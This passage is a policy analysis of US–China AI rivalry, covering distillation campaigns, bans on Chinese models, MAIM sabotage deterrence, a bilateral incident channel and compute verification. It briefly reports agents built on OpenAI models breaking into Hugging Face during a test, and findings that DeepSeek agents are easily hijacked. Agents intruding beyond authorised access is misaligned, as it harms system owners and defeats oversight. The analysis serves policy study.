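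The best-known case under the rule is Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that builds software agents. The American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it in April 2025, and Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark about the deal. Within months Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. The rule may have encouraged the move, but Manus also wanted foreign customers and access to American models. In December 2025 Congress wrote the rule's investment limits into law and told Treasury to widen them. The limits are unlikely to slow the leading Chinese developers much while they can raise money at home and in Hong Kong.

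States began banning the use of DeepSeek within weeks of the shock over its R1 model. Texas barred it from state-issued devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Congress barred it from Defense Department systems in the defence law it passed that December. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security extended the ban to all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

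These bans are a sensible way to keep official data away from DeepSeek's own app, which stores what users type on servers in China. They had no visible effect on DeepSeek's development, because American agencies were never important customers. Private companies can still run DeepSeek's models on American servers.

### Distillation

American laboratories often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but they accuse Chinese developers of using false accounts to collect outputs on a huge scale, in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reported such campaigns. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

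In a September 2026 advisory, US security agencies accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's commerce ministry replied that the charges lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

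Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told senators in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. Much of the public evidence comes from American competitors of the accused companies, though the agencies' advisory makes it harder to dismiss.

It is less clear how much Chinese developers gained. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out before they adopt new restrictions. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the data DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, so the volume of copied data alone does not show how much the developers gained. DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, greatly improved the reasoning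 of much smaller models.

Distillation also matters for the chip controls, because a developer that trains a model on an American model's outputs needs less computing power to develop the same skills. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports sanctions, calls this a loophole in the controls.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded on 23 April 2026 with a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. The memorandum describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. In it, the administration promises to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on defences. The memorandum imposes no penalty and commits the administration only to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other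 governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Congress has considered a stronger response, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would give the executive branch 180 days to determine who had carried out extraction attacks, who had supplied the fraudulent accounts and whether foreign governments had helped. The bill would then create a public list of attackers. Officials from several departments would vote on whether to add each attacker, and some of its majority-owned companies, to the Entity List. The president could also block an attacker's property and transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main legal basis for American financial sanctions.

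The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. The bill is not among the three chip bills in the defence package that Eastland describes.

The bill would allow, but not require, the president to impose sanctions. Just Security's analysis favours this discretion because officials could offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stopped its campaign and proved that it had. A Chinese developer could then avoid the penalty by changing its conduct, which would not exempt it from the chip controls. But the threat has to be believable, and the administration had already shelved its planned listing of DeepSeek. Presidents also had discretion over nuclear sanctions on Pakistan,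 and they put off penalties for years while they needed its help.

Blocking sanctions would do more than an Entity List entry, since they could cut a developer off from American payments, hosting and licensing. They would also cause problems for American companies that had built products on its models, so Just Security suggests exemptions and time to wind down contracts. Neither penalty would fully reach the rest of China's AI industry, because other laboratories can learn from the developer's published models and methods.

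American developers can also defend themselves. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had reduced by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards reduced its revenue and might disrupt honest customers. Trump's adviser David Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

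*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that company defences are necessary but not enough. One developer's safeguards may send distillers to a less protected competitor. Competition law makes cooperation harder, because rival companies are unsure what information they may share. Guidance from the antitrust authorities would be an easy improvement and would not require confronting Beijing.

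### Why nobody can recall published weights

The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 are a file of roughly 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own computers without contacting Moonshot. American officials could order an American website to remove its copy, but other copies would remain on private machines and on websites abroad, and Moonshot could not switch them off either. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

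Users can also change the weights, rename the model and build it into other products. Jin and colleagues found that outside programmers' best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. The House committees say anyone can strip out a published model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Punishing the developer later would not undo these changes.

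### American companies' use of Chinese models

OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different AI models, provides some of the best public data on model use. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models received 60 per cent of the tokens in OpenRouter requests from the United States in August 2026, and that most of those models were Chinese. Chinese models therefore received at least about 30 per cent of the tokens.

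That share does not describe the whole American market. It leaves out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines, but it also leaves out the many large customers that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenRouter's users may also care more about price than most customers do, since the service makes it easy to switch models.

The House committees examined three companies:

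- Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Its chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

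All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. When customers use models over the internet, American ones can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. This comparison leaves out the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own computers.

### Restrictions under discussion in late 2026

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, administration officials considered ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, including security warnings and limits on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would go further by barring federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Zhou notes that an American company could lose federal customers because one component of its product relies on a Chinese model.

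The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models", including American models adapted or distilled from a listed one. This would close an obvious gap but be hard to enforce, because suppliers may not know the origin of every model in their software.

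The House committees' report of 20 November recommended a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. It also asked for their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These proposals would not stop an ordinary company from using a Chinese model such as Qwen. A source at a Chinese laboratory feared a wider ban that would make it illegal to download or deploy Chinese models, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

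The debate may already be changing companies' plans. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, also has a commercial reason to replace Kimi, because it develops the Grok models.

### The case for a ban and the case against

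Supporters of a ban worry that a Chinese model could behave dangerously inside an American company in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren calls this part of the committees' report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have hidden flaws. He notes that DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrusted. There is stronger evidence from CAISI, which found that attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents much more easily than American ones. This supports testing models before companies give them access to important systems, but such testing need not depend on the developer's nationality.

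The committees also fear dependence on Chinese models, which they compare with the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. The comparison with network equipment is useful but imperfect, because a company that has downloaded a model can usually keep using that version and depends on the developer mainly for later improvements. But an embedded model is harder to find than a radio on a tower.

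The most serious danger is that criminals or hostile states will use the models for cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cyber skills, though a five-month lag is within the range that Britain's AISI had already measured. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks that autumn.

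A ban on American use would do almost nothing to prevent such attacks, because the attackers would ignore it. It would also stop American security teams from using the same models for defence, unless it exempted them. Better security at banks and software companies would help more, whichever model an attacker used.

Opponents of a ban argue that small companies would lose cheap tools that they can adapt to their own data, and that American developers would face less pressure to lower their prices. Nvidia, which has lobbied against restrictions, has an interest in the outcome because companies that run open models need chips. American developers that sell access to closed models would gain from a ban.

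A ban on foreign models would be difficult to enforce. Officials could check large companies and federal contractors, but they could hardly check every programmer who has a copy of Qwen. Courts might also reject a ban. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped an attempt to ban TikTok. No court has settled whether model weights count as informational materials. Congress could pass a separate law, but opponents might then argue that publishing weights is protected speech, as researchers once argued about encryption code.

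A ban limited to government systems and critical infrastructure avoids most of these problems because officials can inspect those systems. It also covers the places where a hidden flaw would do the most harm. The case for a general ban is much weaker as long as American companies have no comparable open model at a similar price. Uren and the House committees want the government to support one. The start-up Reflection AI released an American open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026, but it is unlikely to replace the range of Chinese models by itself.

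Beijing may limit the supply of Chinese models before Washington does. On 16 October it published draft export controls on advanced AI and, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), required companies to register covered exports immediately. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that the draft covers models that took 10^26 operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. Some online services that Chinese developers run for foreign customers would fall outside the controls. If Beijing adopts the rules as drafted and refuses export licences for the best models' weights, American companies that want those models may have to send their data to a Chinese developer's service instead of running the models themselves.

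## Threats of sabotage and negotiated limits

Trade measures can slow a foreign AI programme, but they don't set a point at which it must stop. To set one, a government can threaten to damage a rival's project if it passes that point, or negotiate a limit that binds both sides.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will deter one another from racing to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind.) They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply.

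The argument is that a state racing ahead to superintelligence endangers all the others. If that state keeps control of its superintelligence, it could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the system could threaten all of them. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case. They can follow it through espionage and disrupt it by anything from a covert cyber operation to an attack on the data centres. The leading state knows this and holds back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

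"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments keep deterrence through threats of sabotage stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting outsiders see some of what happens inside. It proposes different methods against terrorists and small hostile states, mainly tracking chips and protecting model weights from theft. The United States, however, uses its chip controls chiefly against China, a great power.

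MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear threats deterred each superpower from using weapons that both already had, and each would have known if the other had launched an attack that called for retaliation. MAIM would deter a state from developing a capability, and its rival would have to strike first. This more closely resembles the attack on China's nuclear programme that American officials studied and President Johnson's advisers rejected in 1964.

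### Testing the premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and estimates the probability of each. He works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and he collects points from critics there, at RAND and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as from a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is threatening sabotage.

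The first claim is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney puts the probability of this at about 70 per cent. Once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and American laboratories probably can't stop Chinese spies from seeing it happen. However, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will ever lead to superintelligence. Even an early superintelligence would also struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon. This objection is serious because a country that can still launch dozens of warheads keeps its power to deter.

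The second claim, given a probability of about 60 per cent, is that China would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months. China has a strong motive, since no promise Washington makes today could bind it once it became dominant. But China might fear retaliation more than American dominance, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models.

China would also have trouble deciding when to attack. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Defenders of MAIM answer that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. They add that China would start with small attacks, which would show Washington where the limits were. This answers the objection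 that MAIM can't work without a clear threshold, but it makes MAIM look less safe, because the two countries would be discovering each other's limits after the attacks had begun.

The third claim is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney again puts the probability at about 60 per cent. American voters probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about AI supremacy, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI. However, American leaders might think China was bluffing, or that backing down would look weak. They could also move their AI work to protected or scattered sites, but this would take time and money, and most computing power is still concentrated in a few places.

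Multiplying the three gives Delaney's overall estimate:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He therefore estimates about a one-in-four chance that threats or attacks of this kind will slow AI by six months or more. This estimate depends heavily on the inputs, which are personal judgements. If each probability were 80 per cent, the result would be about 51 per cent, and if each were 50 per cent, it would be about 13 per cent.

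Under Delaney's six-month test, the second claim is true only if attacks actually cause a delay. But a threat that works never has to be carried out, as Miller argued about nuclear sanctions. Delaney does say that Washington might choose not to race if it expected an attack, but his test leaves out that outcome.

Even if MAIM works, it may not be desirable. Delaney thinks that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time researchers need to make superintelligence safe, and how one feels about a future that China helps to shape. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a high risk of conflict to get one.

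MAIM also conflicts with another part of the strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. They want laboratories to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals, but deterrence works only if rival governments can monitor and sabotage a project. Delaney accepts that supporters of MAIM should therefore not want American laboratories to have the highest level of security. It is hard to see how a laboratory could remain vulnerable to Chinese intelligence and still keep everyone else out.

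### Whether Washington has made such threats

Delaney notes that the same logic applies if China leads and the United States threatens sabotage. Officials in Washington would have to believe that a Chinese project endangered the country's survival and be willing to attack a nuclear power over it. Most published estimates in 2026 put Chinese models some months behind American ones, so US officials had little reason to consider sabotage yet.

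Washington's published measures against Chinese AI don't show that it has adopted such threats. The chip rules, the AI Action Plan and the White House memorandum on distillation rely on licences, trade pressure and help for American companies. Secret plans may exist, but they would not amount to MAIM, since a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it.

CNAS proposed an exercise on when Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort. The exercise would not commit anyone to act, but it could give officials who had never discussed the question a chance to do so before a crisis.

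### Resilience and reassurance

Mutual sabotage requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. They see serious danger in an all-out race, which they attribute to countries' belief that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

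They draw on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. For example, a country whose missile submarines would survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire first in a crisis, and its enemy has less to gain from attacking.

This approach would spare Washington from having to decide which Chinese model or data centre justified a war. It could prepare in the same way whether AGI arrived suddenly or gradually. The strategy is weaker if the first country to build AGI gains a decisive lead, because defences designed for today's threats might not hold. China might also misread the preparations. Delaney lists protected data centres among the policies that suit someone who wants the United States to race, and Beijing can't easily tell whether they are meant for racing or for defence.

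*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that reassuring rivals is another way to lower the risk of preventive war. A state starts such a war because it fears what a stronger opponent will do later, so the leading state can reassure rivals by showing that it won't use its lead to destroy other governments.

It is difficult to make this believable. Delaney mentions the possibility of building American AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. He also points out that a dominant United States might leave China alone because the harm from a confrontation would outweigh the gains. That could reassure Beijing somewhat, but the reassurance would depend on American self-interest rather than a promise.

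Reassurance would constrain the United States less than a limit would, since the country could keep developing AI while making its intentions clearer. So far, US officials have mostly stressed the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

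### Talks with China, from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

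Under Trump, the United States and China began a new AI dialogue in September 2026, four months after the Beijing summit. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) says that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States, and that officials prepared the next one through trade talks. The people discussing AI safety are therefore also bargaining over tariffs and minerals. This gives them more to offer each other, but a dispute over chips could interrupt the safety talks.

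The two governments described the September agreement in similar terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which promise a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one.

The channel responds to a danger that became easy to imagine in July, when nearly 700 software agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a test. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that nobody had ordered an attack if a similar accident involved sensitive American or Chinese systems. The investor Stephen Wu adds that the channel's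 value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest how such a channel would work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each country first needs a system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can't share information it doesn't have. The two governments then have to agree when to notify each other, and probably need technical staff to do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

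People on the Chinese side seem to want firm obligations. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, says the two sides should agree on which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would be the hardest item to accept, because they would make reporting over a telephone line something like a treaty duty. The piece also calls for a common scale of AI risks, starting with a definition of "major risk".

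Bessent had more modest aims. He said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough, though according to the Chinese account they promised more cooperation on AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This commitment is broader than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*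 notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Such a rule limits behaviour instead of capabilities, as Vaynman and Volpe suggested. But an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or merely approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

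The exchange due in November was a separate meeting. According to the Taiwanese report, both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, described it as upcoming. Both sources were written before that date, so they show that the governments planned the meeting, but not whether it took place or produced anything. On this evidence, September's session is the only completed round of the new dialogue.

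In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would suit current relations quite well, because each government could apply a shared standard to its own companies without inspecting the other's.

A limit on development itself seems much further away. Chris McGuire, the former American official, said September's results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

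### Checking that a rival keeps to a limit

Suppose the United States and China nevertheless agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Delaney warns that without good verification, each would be tempted to break the agreement first, for fear that the other was already doing so.

Inspectors would need a list of all the advanced chips in each country and a way to tell what those chips had been doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's own account. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden training run uses a share f of the chips, and inspectors check n chips at random, the probability that they find at least one involved is:

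P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the run uses 10 per cent of the chips, inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching it with 22 checks. If it uses 1 per cent, they need about 230 checks for the same chance. Both numbers are small for a country with hundreds of thousands of chips.

The calculation assumes that the list is complete, which is where verification is most likely to fail. A secret site with 5,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, would take about 19 months to complete 10^26 operations. But Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computing. With a similar gain in efficiency, the secret site could take less than two months to produce a model as good as those the limit was meant to prevent. The two governments would have to negotiate a lower limit each time methods improved.

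Finding 5,000 missing chips would be hard. The middle estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000, enough for 28 sites with 5,000 chips each. The United States also has no independent count of the chips Huawei makes, and China would have similar doubts about the number of American chips.

Vaynman and Volpe warned that inspections close enough to detect a forbidden training run could also expose secrets. Counting chips and confirming their location reveal much less. A limit on the number of chips would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on models, but it would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses the same chips.

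Better technology could solve only some of these verification problems. Hendrycks and colleagues treat locating a chip as a fairly well-defined technical task. They consider it an open-ended problem to verify that a country has retired its old chips and to adapt the checks as AI changes, so governments will have to keep working on both. Delaney recommends more research on verification whatever one thinks of MAIM, since a government that wants a limit later can't develop the tools quickly.

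### What states would get for holding back

A country that accepts limits will want something in return. The 2024 paper by Haydn Belfield that proposed joint training by the United States and its allies also describes an inspection agency and a non-proliferation agreement. The main reward for accepting limits would be access to advanced chips.

| Proposal | What a state accepts | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
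| An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | Common rules for frontier developers, with outside checks | Evidence that other members follow the same rules |
| A chip agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Regulation that the agency has certified | The right to import advanced chips |
| A joint project led by the United States | Frontier training through the project instead of alone | A share in the resulting systems |

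The first two would work together. The agency would certify a country's regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import the chips. This would turn American export controls into a shared system with published terms, so Malaysia or Saudi Arabia would know how to qualify. At present much depends on how BIS reviews each application.

Chips are a strong reward for countries like these, which can't make their own, but a much weaker one for China, which turned away most H200s in 2026. In exchange for limits on its own AI, China would probably want a promise of limits on American AI, comparable to the promise of disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without that promise, Beijing would have little reason to see the chip agreement as more than the existing export controls with more countries enforcing them.

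The joint project offers the most to allies. A French or Korean developer that can't afford to match the largest American companies could take part in frontier training and have some say over how the project uses the results. Washington would have to share technology that it now leaves to private firms, and none of its recent agreements with allies goes that far.

A joint project could also make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. Beijing might see it much as Moscow saw the Multilateral Force, the proposed NATO nuclear force that was an obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It might even see the project as the kind of bid for dominance that, under MAIM, rivals are expected to sabotage. If Washington wanted both the project and a treaty, it would probably have to let Chinese inspectors check what the project was training.
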